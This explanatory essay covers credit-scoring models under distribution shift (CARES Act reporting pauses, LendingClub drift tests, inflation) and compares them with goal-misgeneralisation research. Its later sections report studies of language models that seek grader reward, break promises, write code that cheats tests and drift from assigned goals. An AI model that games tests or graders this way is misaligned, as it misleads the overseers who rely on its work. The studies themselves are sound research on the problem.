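The strongest argument for the rule is that a temporary shock should not do lasting damage. *Furnishers' Obligations for Consumer Credit Information Under the CARES Act*, published in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, presents the rule as a protection for consumers affected by the pandemic. A late payment stays on a credit report for seven years. Liberty Street Economics estimates from 2016–2019 data that a first serious student-loan delinquency lowered borrowers' credit scores by 87 to 171 points on average, with the largest falls among those with the best scores. Without the rule, a waiter who missed payments after being laid off in April 2020 could have paid more for credit until 2027, even if he was rehired that autumn.

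If a waiter defaults because the government has ordered restaurants to close, his default is weak evidence of how he will repay a loan in an ordinary year. Labelling him a defaulter could have made a model less accurate, so for a lender interested in normal conditions, "current" may have been the better of two poor labels.

The argument weakens with time. Unemployment had fallen back below 4% by early 2022, but the student-loan pause continued until September 2023, and missed payments went unreported for another year. By then the records omitted financial trouble that had little to do with the original shock.

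A second defence is that the label "current" was often accurate. Some borrowers kept paying through an agreed pause, and others recovered once it ended. When reporting resumed in early 2025, 23.7% of student-loan borrowers with a payment due were seriously behind or in default, so about three-quarters were not. Since then, roughly 7.4 million people, just over 17% of all borrowers, have been at least 90 days late at some point. About half as many, 3.6 million, had newly defaulted by March 2026. Some of the rest had caught up, and others had not yet reached the 270-day threshold for default.

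When every borrower is recorded as "current", the label can be right for most of them, but a model can't learn from it which quarter of them will fall behind. Older records would not have helped much either. Only about one in four of the new defaulters had been late or in default in 2019, while nearly 30% had been paying on time. Most of the others had no student loan then, or no payment due.

### Dropping, relabelling or modelling the paused months separately

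Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers and pauses payments for 200 of them. Of those 200, 50 keep paying and 150 pay nothing, including 60 who would have defaulted without the pause. Another 24 default among the 800 whose payments continued. The lender can then arrive at very different default rates from the same events:

| Treatment of the 200 paused loans | Defaults counted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
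| Keep them as "current" | 24 of 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Drop them | 24 of 800 | 3.0% |
| Relabel all non-payers as defaulted | 174 of 1,000 | 17.4% |
| What would have happened without the pause | 84 of 1,000 | 8.4% |

Dropping the paused loans is simple but leaves out the people most likely to have been in trouble. Dropping the whole period avoids that selection but discards a lot of data. With a two-year window, the student-loan gap from spring 2020 to autumn 2024 overlaps every window that starts between spring 2018 and autumn 2024, a span of six and a half years. Dropping the period also leaves the inputs uncorrected, since a credit score from 2023 is still based on records that omit the late payments.

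Relabelling makes sense where borrowers owed payments and only the reporting had stopped, as in the on-ramp year. The shadow delinquency rate shows that the data for this exist, although an analyst would need to find the missed payments hidden by the Education Department's resets. During the pause, relabelling would give the same label to a borrower who sensibly kept the money and one who had none. Refinanced loans in Argentina pose a similar problem, but those borrowers at least have a new repayment schedule to meet.

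For the paused months, the safest choice is probably to give "paused" its own category and label borrowers by what they do afterwards. A lender could wait until each borrower has owed payments for 12 months and then apply the normal 90-day rule. Comment codes can help identify the paused accounts if lenders entered them consistently. This approach keeps the borrowers who needed help in the data without guessing what they would have done, but it delays the labels. Anyone relying on credit reports could not have observed a full year of student-loan payments until late 2025, more than five years after the pause began, and most borrowers on the SAVE plan still had no usable label in spring 2026.

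## LendingClub and other loan datasets: what tests for change detect

Lenders seldom know in advance what kind of change they face, so researchers have devised tests that look for change in the loan records themselves. These tests need the date of each loan, which most of the older public datasets leave out. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* lists seven datasets without dates, including ones from Germany, Australia, Taiwan and Japan. LendingClub, an American company that matched borrowers with individual investors, published more than a million dated loans, and much of the recent research relies on them.

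### Five tests on loans from 2013 and 2016

Shoeibi and colleagues trained logistic regression and two models that each combine many decision trees on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013, then tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. They fixed their thresholds before interpreting any results, so they could not adjust them to suit a conclusion.

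| Test | What it measures | Result for 2016 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Change in AUROC from 2013 to 2016 | rose by 0.007–0.017 | stable if it falls by less than 0.02 |
| Oracle gap | AUROC advantage of a new model trained on 2016 loans | 0.008–0.016 | small if below 0.02 |
| Calibration | Average gap between predicted and actual default rates | 7.1–8.1 percentage points | poor if above 5 points |
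| Input–label links | Change in how well each input alone predicts default, relative to random variation | 2.5 times for numbers, 1.4 times for categories | low up to 2 times, high from 3 times |
| Planted change | Whether the oracle gap responds to a change the researchers made themselves | clear only for the largest change | 0.05 above the real gap |

The oracle gap tests whether retraining would help. The researchers trained a new model on 80% of the 2016 loans and compared it with the 2013 model on the remaining 20%. If the relationship between borrower information and default had changed greatly, the new model should have performed much better. It was only slightly better, even though it was trained on about 100,000 more loans.

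The models clearly failed on calibration. To measure it, the researchers sorted borrowers into ten equal groups by predicted risk and averaged the gap between each group's predicted and actual default rates. They then shifted each model's intercept so that its average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. This cut the average gap by 64–93%, to between 0.5 and 2.9 percentage points.

A rise in the default rate from 15.6% to 23.3% multiplies the odds of default by about 1.64. Adjusting every borrower's predicted odds by that factor would raise a predicted risk of 10% to about 15% and one of 30% to about 41%, without changing how borrowers rank. But a lender could not have made this correction when approving the loans, because it requires knowing how the 2016 loans turned out. Shoeibi and colleagues use it only to diagnose the problem.

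### How large a change could the audit miss?

Finding no change is reassuring only if the test would have detected one, so Shoeibi and colleagues altered a copy of the 2016 labels using a rule based on borrowers' credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. They applied the rule at three strengths, which changed 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the labels, and measured how much larger the oracle gap was than in the real data.

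On average it grew by 0.006, 0.021 and 0.055, so only the strongest change passed the threshold of 0.05. Even that result depends on the random forest, one of the three methods, counting more in the average because it was run several times. Giving each method equal weight lowers 0.055 to 0.048. Taken separately, only the random forests passed.

The audit could therefore miss a change that reversed 4.6% of the labels, equivalent to more than 13,000 of the 2016 loans. Part of the reason is that the models, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.66, captured only a weak relationship between borrower information and default, and a small change in a weak relationship is hard to detect.

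### Why the cause of the higher default rate is unknown

The rise in defaults looks like a prior shift, but it may come from which loans the public dataset includes rather than from borrowers. The dataset contains only loans that had been repaid or had defaulted by the date it was compiled. It does not give that date, the length of each loan or when each loan ended.

LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years. Borrowers could default or repay early at any time, but those who paid on schedule finished only at the end of the term. Suppose 1,000 three-year loans produce 156 defaults and 422 early repayments, both spread evenly over the term, and the other 422 borrowers pay on schedule. The default rate will be 15.6% in a dataset compiled after the three years, but 27% in one compiled halfway through, when 78 of the 289 finished loans are defaults.

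Some or all of the increase could be explained by 2016 loans that were still running at the cut-off date, if there were many of them. Shoeibi and colleagues looked for a pattern by month of issue within each year, but the results were inconsistent. They conclude that the dataset cannot be used to separate a real change in borrowers from the effect of unfinished loans. A recording rule and borrower behaviour can therefore produce the same change in the label, but the lender's correct response depends on the cause. The lender should raise its risk estimates if borrowers had become riskier, but doing so would make the model worse if the dataset was merely incomplete.

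### When to update a model

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared ways of maintaining a model over nine years. The study used 1.35 million LendingClub loans issued from 2007 to 2018, trained an initial model on loans issued before 2010, and tested each approach on every later year. It assigned a cost of 5 units to retraining a model and 1 to recalibrating it, which means adjusting its probabilities without changing its ranking.

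They also measured how much the model's performance fluctuated. If Aₜ is AUROC in year t, Cₜ is the calibration error and T is the number of years, volatility is

V = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ (|Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁|).

| Approach | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
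| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update only when an alarm goes off | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Retraining every year gave the best predictions, but Rahman and Tabassum favour the alarm, which gave the steadiest performance at about a quarter of the cost. They report a cost of 12 units for the alarm, although the one retraining and two recalibrations it needed would add up to 7. They do not explain the difference, which may be the cost of training the first model.

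The evidence for steadiness is thin. Volatility counts an improvement as heavily as a decline, so a useless model whose performance never changed would score zero, the best possible result. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only the years in which performance got worse, annual retraining did better. They also chose the alarm's thresholds using data from the same nine years they used to judge it, an advantage no lender would have. Annual retraining had its own unrealistic advantage, because it used outcomes for the previous year's loans, many of which would not have finished. Because the inputs closely match those in the audit, the data very probably have the same problem with unfinished loans, which would be worst in the last few years.

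The alarm can also miss a change in how often similar borrowers default. It first compares the distribution of each input with its distribution in recent years. If the inputs have changed very little, the alarm does not go off, even if calibration is already poor. In Argentina, similar borrowers began to default more often as inflation fell, so the predictions of a lender whose applicants looked the same as before could have become inaccurate without setting off this alarm.

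### An early warning in credit-card data

A different method follows the model's errors on individual customers. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, tested it on 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company. The label was default within nine months of opening the account, and 1.8% of the customers defaulted in that time. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005, used 2006 data to estimate how much the errors normally vary, and monitored the models from January 2007 to August 2008.

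For a logistic regression, a customer's score vector is

s = (y − p) × x,

where y is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted risk, and x lists the customer's information, plus a 1 for the intercept. These vectors average zero over the training data. For example, if the model gives 50 customers a risk of 2% and one defaults, the intercept part of the sum is 0.98 − 49 × 0.02, which is zero. If two default, the sum is 1. The other parts of the vector show whether the errors are larger for customers with, say, high card balances, which would mean that the weight on card balances is out of date.

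One customer's vector is mostly noise, so Zhang and colleagues tracked a running average,

zₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁,

with λ at 0.001, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 customers. They combined its parts into a single number and set off an alarm when that number rose above a limit based on 2006.

The alarm went off steadily from about March 2007. A more common method, which tracks a model's error rate (the share of customers it classifies wrongly), gave no steady alarm until about January 2008. The error rate can miss a change because more mistakes in one group can cancel out fewer in another. Suppose a model classifies 100 customers as safe and 100 as risky, and two more in each group default than before. The model makes two more mistakes among the safe customers and two fewer among the risky ones, so its error rate stays the same.

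Zhang and colleagues also examined the change in each weight separately. The intercept drifted upwards, which they interpret as a higher risk of default among customers with the same information. The weight on an older in-house credit score fell. The plain average of y − p showed no clear upward trend, so part of the rise in the intercept may have offset the falling weight on the old score rather than reflected a higher risk for the typical customer.

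The way the study dates customers may also have affected its results. It enters defaulters on the day they default and everyone else nine months after they open an account. If a company goes from opening 1,000 accounts a month to 2,000, defaults from the new accounts begin to appear months before the matching good payers. With a true default rate of 2%, the share of defaulters among customers entering the data would climb towards 4% before falling back. A burst of new accounts before 2007 could therefore have set off the alarm even if customers were no riskier. But both monitoring methods used the same dates, so this would not explain why the score vectors gave a clear signal ten months earlier.

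### The Home Credit competition

In 2024, the consumer lender Home Credit ran a public competition that rewarded models for staying accurate. The dataset had about 1.5 million rows, according to Medina and Kwong, in *Home Credit Risk Stability II*, a summary of one team's project, and about 3.14% of the cases were defaults, according to slides from the Erdős Institute. The organisers calculated each model's Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUROC − 1, for every week of loan applications. They then fitted a straight line through the weekly figures and scored the model as

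average Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × (standard deviation of the residuals),

where a is the slope of the line and the residuals are the distances of the weekly figures from it. A falling line lowers the score, but a rising one earns nothing extra.

The penalty for a falling Gini is severe. A model with a Gini of 0.60 every week for a year would score 0.60. A second model, whose Gini starts at 0.75 and falls by 0.002 a week to 0.65, would rank borrowers better every week but score only 0.524, because the penalty subtracts 0.176 from its average of 0.70.

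The scoring formula was a proxy for the stability the lender wanted, and competitors soon noticed that they could raise their scores by making their models worse. If the owner of the declining model spoils its early predictions so that its Gini is 0.65 throughout, the score rises from 0.524 to 0.65. *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*, from the Chinese data-science publication Coggle数据科学 (2024), described this weakness while the competition was under way. The organisers replied that they would extend the competition and change the test data to resemble real use more closely, since a model in use has only past data.

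Multiplying the slope by 88 also multiplies its random error. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, applied the measure to 300,000 of the cases, training on the first 65 weeks and testing on the last 27. A sample of that size has only about 100 defaults a week, so chance can move a week's Gini by around 0.06. Over 27 weeks, this gives a standard error of about 0.0015 for the slope and 0.13 for the score. Tan found that three additional inputs, which a neural network had learned from borrowers' histories, raised the score by 0.22–0.30, but could not rule out that the true improvement was zero.

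Like AUROC, the measure would also miss a rise in defaults that left the ranking unchanged.

### Benchmarks since TableShift and WhyShift

TableShift and WhyShift, two dataset collections from 2023, made it easier to study how models for tabular data perform when the data changes. TableShift has 15 prediction tasks, including one on home-equity credit lines, but it splits those borrowers by estimated risk rather than by date. WhyShift found that changes in P(Y | X), known as concept drift, were the most common kind of shift in its datasets, which suggests that concept drift is not rare.

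Later studies have examined the effects of time more closely, though not always with loan data. Holzinger and Colletti used school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. They trained models on data up to each of a series of dates and tested them on every earlier and later period. They found that the models that were most accurate on data similar to their training data tended to deteriorate fastest. Kiefer and Mayock had already done something similar with American mortgages, testing each year's model on every other year's loans.

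In one of the hardest tests on loans, Tan trained models on Fannie Mae mortgages made up to 2005 and tested them on those made in 2007–2009. The default rate rose from 1.3% for 2004 loans to 9.8% for 2007 loans, yet the baseline model's AUROC was 0.857 on the 2007–2009 loans, compared with 0.885 on a random sample from all years. The model had an advantage over the one Rajan and colleagues tested on subprime loans, because its inputs included each borrower's first year of payments.

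Tan also gave the model the unemployment rate and the change in house prices. Adding them as ordinary inputs lowered AUROC on the crisis loans by 0.002, because the model had learned cut-offs from the boom that did not suit the crash. Tan then used the same two series to adjust how the model summarised payment histories, such as how quickly an old missed payment stopped counting. This raised AUROC by 0.015–0.021, and by 0.006–0.013 on Freddie Mac loans.

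The improvement came mainly from comparing loans made in different years rather than from ranking borrowers within a year. This suggests that a model can learn to adjust its risk estimates to the economy if its training data vary enough. When Tan trained a model only on loans from 2004, the gain was much smaller. A model trained only on records from periods of low inflation would likewise learn little about high inflation.

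Tan repeated the test for the pandemic, training on mortgages from 2015–2016 and testing on those from 2020–2021. Unemployment reached 14.8%, but the recorded default rates were 0.68% and 1.00%, close to the 0.83–0.89% in the training data. The gain on Fannie Mae loans was only a quarter to a third as large as in the financial crisis. Before running the test, Tan had warned that agreed payment pauses changed how defaults were recorded. If the pauses kept real distress out of the records, a correct prediction of distress would have counted as an error.

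### A perfect model under 200% inflation

Suppose a lender trains a model while inflation is 30% and keeps using it when inflation reaches 200%. The same kinds of people apply, the same people repay, and every input is a ratio, so none of the inputs grow with prices. The model predicts perfectly, giving a risk of 0 to everyone who will repay and 1 to everyone who will default.

| Test | Result under 200% inflation |
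|---|---|
| Ranking | AUROC is 1, as before |
| Oracle gap | 0, since no new model can do better |
| Calibration | no error |
| Input–label links | no change beyond random variation |
| Score vectors | y − p is 0 for every customer, so the alarm never goes off |
| Home Credit score | 1, the highest possible |

The lender approves only people who will repay. At 60% interest, each loan of 100 still returns only 53 in real terms, a loss of 47%.

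The planted-change test would add to the false confidence. It would detect the change if the lender altered enough labels, so the audit would appear sensitive. Under the rules Shoeibi and colleagues set in advance, stable results like these count as no evidence of strong drift, and the suggested response is routine monitoring. A more useful planted change would triple the price index and leave the labels unchanged. None of the tests in the table would detect it, because none uses prices.

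With inputs in currency units, some tests would detect a change. If incomes and loan sizes tripled, Rahman and Tabassum's measure of input change would very probably pass its upper threshold. Ranking and calibration would still be perfect, so under their rule the lender would then retrain the model, paying to fit the same label again.

Adversarial validation could do some harm when inflation is high. This method trains a second model to tell old loans from new ones, and an AUROC near 0.5 means the two groups look alike. One version then keeps only the old loans that most resemble the new ones. If inflation had tripled nominal incomes, an ordinary applicant would resemble a past borrower who earned three times as much in real terms. The lender would then predict how ordinary people repay from the records of people who were well-off.

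Analysts also have good reasons to ignore some alarms about inputs. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Each check counts as a credit enquiry, so a model that treats several recent enquiries as a warning sign will rate people as riskier when nothing about them has changed. The population stability index for such an input is

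Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of borrowers in category i before and after. If the share with more than two recent enquiries rises from 10% to 30%, the index is 0.27, above the usual alarm level of 0.25. The number itself does not distinguish a marketing campaign from a currency collapse.

### Where the public data come from

Researchers have had little chance to notice this blind spot, because the best-known dated loan data come from the United States in years of low inflation. From 2007 to 2018, American inflation ranged from slightly below zero to just under 4% a year, so full repayment of a one-year loan of 100 at 15% would have been worth between about 111 and 115 after inflation. Mermelstein's two Argentine loans, made little more than two years apart, would have returned about 76 and 129. In the American data, "repaid" and "recovered the expected value" mean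 nearly the same thing, so a test that ignores prices misses almost nothing.

Some of the alternatives come from Brazil. Barddal and colleagues (2020) released three datasets from Brazilian lenders and credit-scoring companies and compared ordinary models with ones that update month by month. *A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014) describes 762,966 records from a Brazilian lender, dated 2009–2010. In the part used to build models, 27.3% of customers had fallen at least 60 days late within a year. That rate is very high, but Brazilian inflation was only about 4–6% in those years, so borrowers who did pay returned roughly the value they owed.

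Loans from one high-inflation year would not be enough either, since a test for change needs data from at least two economic regimes. An online textbook chapter, *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation*, warns that in volatile economies such as Vietnam's, testing a model on a single recent quarter can mislead.

To expose the blind spot, the records would also need the date and amount of every payment, not just a yes-or-no label, for loans made before and after a large change in inflation. The LendingClub dataset in the audit doesn't include how long each loan lasted, so nobody could calculate the loans' real returns even with a reliable price index. Argentine banks must hold detailed payment records for 2022 to 2026, but the arrears figures that the central bank publishes each month are totals.

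## CoinRun: an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

A lender whose model predicts repayment perfectly can still lose nearly half the value of its loans, because repayment no longer measures what the lender wants. AI researchers have studied a related failure, in which the training signal remains correct but the system learns the wrong goal. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin.

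In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It practised on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a route. But the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

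The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent often hit the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a fixed routine that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed. The original result was a little less clear, because that agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

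In an ordinary level, running right and running to the end wall look the same. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A single training run with a correct reward had therefore taught the agent and the critic two different wrong goals, running right and reaching the wall.

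Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem. The agent went for the coin far more often, and moving the coin in more levels helped further. The agent learned this from a very small penalty. An agent that misses 41% of the moved coins, as Armstrong's did, loses roughly 0.02 × 0.41 × 10, or 0.08 points per level out of a possible 10. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

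### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. This can happen even when developers train the system with the reward they intended. In the training levels, the behaviour that is best for some other reward is also best for the intended one, so training cannot distinguish the two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. In the new levels, the two rewards favour different behaviour, and the agent does what is best for the unintended one.

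An agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has lost its skills, which is a different problem from pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by testing whether the pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed rule for reacting to nearby squares. They constructed paths in a grid to try this. The method gave a path to the wrong goal a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and gave about 7% to a path that mostly wandered.

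Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way that fits a different goal. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which a computer asks for each unknown value before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

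### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Many goals can fit the same training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in which goals agents learn. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve had a single target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had two targets to reach in order. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair.

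The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had not required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will do when the features of the rewarded object no longer appear together.

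Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Mazes are very different from loans, but if a lender updates an existing neural network on recent records instead of training a new one, the network might likewise keep some of what it learned under the old economic conditions.

### Training on the worst cases

If a few unusual levels can correct the goal, a developer could search for the levels that expose a wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this idea. Regret is the difference between the best possible result in a level and the result the agent got:

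G(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected reward and V* is the highest expected reward any policy could earn there. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the largest regret that an adversary can produce by choosing the levels.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese and always runs to the top-left corner. Ignoring the small cost of a longer route, its regret is 0 when the cheese is in that corner and 1 when it is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, the mouse averages 0.99, so ordinary training can raise its average by at most 0.01. An adversary would always choose levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse would average 0.

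Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary training that stops within ε of the best average score can leave the wrong goal in place if the levels that reveal it make up a share of ε or less. A policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum falls at most ε short of the best average score on any mix of the available levels.

In experiments on three maze tasks, ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels in two tasks and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest one, which edits levels and was given the best possible score for each, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

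Outside a simple maze, developers rarely know the best possible score. When the same method had to estimate that score in a task about collecting keys to open chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The method underestimated the best possible score in levels that could reveal a wrong goal, because high scores were so rare there.

Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person settle the ambiguity. Using their company's proprietary method, they formed two candidate rewards from unlabelled images of 50 new CoinRun levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between two pictures, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without any human choice, a version that pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42%.

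### Tests on language models

Varied training may not help when a language model has learned to aim for reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that pursues the developers' goal.

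To distinguish them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The grader's rewards had to conflict with the leadership's preferences in these documents because a model might otherwise assume that the developers wanted whatever the grader rewarded.

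Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, so the percentages may not apply to safety-trained models. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, because both early copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before reading them, but that cannot explain the difference between the copies. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

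Training on more tasks would not necessarily correct a reward-seeking model, because it earns full marks on each new task if it correctly predicts the grader's preferences. If the grader makes a mistake, training rewards the model for following the mistake.

A model trained on correct outcomes may still learn the wrong behaviour, even when the test problems resemble the training problems. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used coding problems that each included one incorrect test. Under a prompt that encouraged cheating, GPT-4o-mini wrote special code to pass the bad test 28% of the time. The researchers kept 146 honest solutions and trained the model on them without the prompt. It then cheated more often than before. They attribute this to the reasoning that came with the honest solutions, which often focused on passing the tests. GPT-4.1, which had cheated often to begin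 with, cheated less after the same training. The researchers distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation because the training and test problems were of the same kind.

Other studies give an agent a goal in written instructions and test whether the agent keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models run a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either profit or low emissions, while news and messages from staff pushed the models towards the other. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in line with the goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A firmer instruction to ignore the other goal reduced these scores significantly.

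*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when those models took over a fund that the older GPT-4o-mini had moved away from its stated goal, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, several models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. Small differences between models mean little because each test had only ten runs. The drift also came from what the agents read while working, so it is weaker evidence about the goals that training instils.

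### A correct reward and a label that lost its meaning

In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every level, including those where the agent failed. A lending model under hyperinflation can have the opposite problem, because it correctly learns to predict repayment, but repayment stops measuring what the lender wants.

| | CoinRun with the coin moved | Lending under hyperinflation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | collect the coin | recover real value |
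| Training signal | reward for the coin | "repaid" |
| What the system learned | run to the right | predict "repaid" |
| Score on the training signal | low | can stay high |

The last row matters most in practice. Anyone who measured the agent's reward in the new levels would see the failure at once, but a lender who checks predictions only against the repayment label might not notice a similar failure.

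Langosco and colleagues classify a failure like the lender's as reward misspecification, in which a system scores well on a reward that does not capture what its designers want. They note that a designer may choose a proxy that works in training but fails elsewhere. "Repaid" was a reasonable label while inflation was low, although the word "misspecification" may suggest that somebody made a mistake at the start.

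*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together. A model trained on Lebanon's records from 2020 to 2022 could have both, since those records count heavily discounted repayments as full ones and can make borrowers without dollar accounts look safe. Once the cheap official exchange rate behind that pattern ended, the model could predict even the label badly.

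### Why more varied records may not help

Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it. If the developers had rewarded the agent for reaching the wall, moving the coin in every level would not have given the agent a reason to collect it. Adding loans from a hyperinflation to a lender's records is like moving the coin but still rewarding the agent for reaching the wall.

A lender that trains on several regimes chooses the model f that minimises

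Σ wₑ × Eₑ[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where wₑ is the share of loans from regime e, Eₑ is the average within that regime, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The real value recovered, U, does not appear. A repayment worth 123 and one worth 53 both enter the formula as "repaid". If the same kinds of borrowers repay in both regimes, the best model is the same whatever the mix.

Searching for the worst case does not help either if the lender measures regret by the label. A model that predicts every repayment correctly has zero regret in every regime, so an adversary looking for high-regret cases finds none. Measured in real value, the loan made at 60% interest under 200% inflation has a regret of at least 47 per 100 lent, compared with buying something that kept its value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly that their method assumes a reliable reward in the levels that reveal the wrong goal.

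Training on varied loan records can still help when borrowers change their behaviour, as they did in Argentina after 2023. A model trained on loans from periods of high inflation and rapid disinflation, with inflation as an input, could predict defaults better, but it would still treat all repayments as equally valuable.

### Does a scoring model have a goal?

A logistic regression only turns borrower information into a probability, but it can still learn the wrong goal under the definition used by Shah and colleagues, which doesn't require a system to have an inner representation of a goal or desire. They apply the definition to image classifiers, including one for pneumonia that partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. For a predictor on its own, though, it is just as accurate to say that it learned the wrong pattern.

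The word "goal" is more useful for the whole lending system, which combines the predictor with a rule for approving loans. Shah and colleagues describe a similar combination in a flight-booking assistant. It learns weights for price, stops and night travel from a customer's past bookings, and a separate rule uses those weights to book the highest-scoring flight. The customer wants cheap daytime flights with no stops, but the past bookings also fit someone who avoids stops and likes expensive night flights. If the assistant learns the second set of preferences, it books the worst flight on offer.

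In lending, the same predictor can serve different goals. On the earlier loan of 100 at 60% interest, a defaulter pays half of the 160 owed, so if the predicted risk of default is p, the lender expects to collect 160 − 80p.

| Approval rule | Borrowers approved |
|---|---|
| Collect at least 100 in currency | risk up to 75% |
| Recover at least 100 in real value, 30% inflation | risk up to 37.5% |
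| Recover at least 100 in real value, 200% inflation | none |

The predictions are identical in all three rows. A system using the first rule would keep lending under 200% inflation, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right. It would act as if its goal were to collect currency, regardless of what its owners wanted.

The comparison with CoinRun is closer for an automated lender than for a bank where staff make the final decision. Even an automated lender is easier to correct than the CoinRun agent, because its approval rule is usually a short formula that someone can rewrite in an afternoon. The agent's tendency to run right was spread through the weights of a neural network, so the researchers had to retrain the agent to change it.

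## Ways to define a goal that survives a change of regime

Finding a measure that will still mean the same thing after prices, laws or borrowers change is harder for a lender than rewriting an approval rule once it knows what the rule should aim for. Central banks faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began targeting the money supply to try to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were among the measures chosen as targets.

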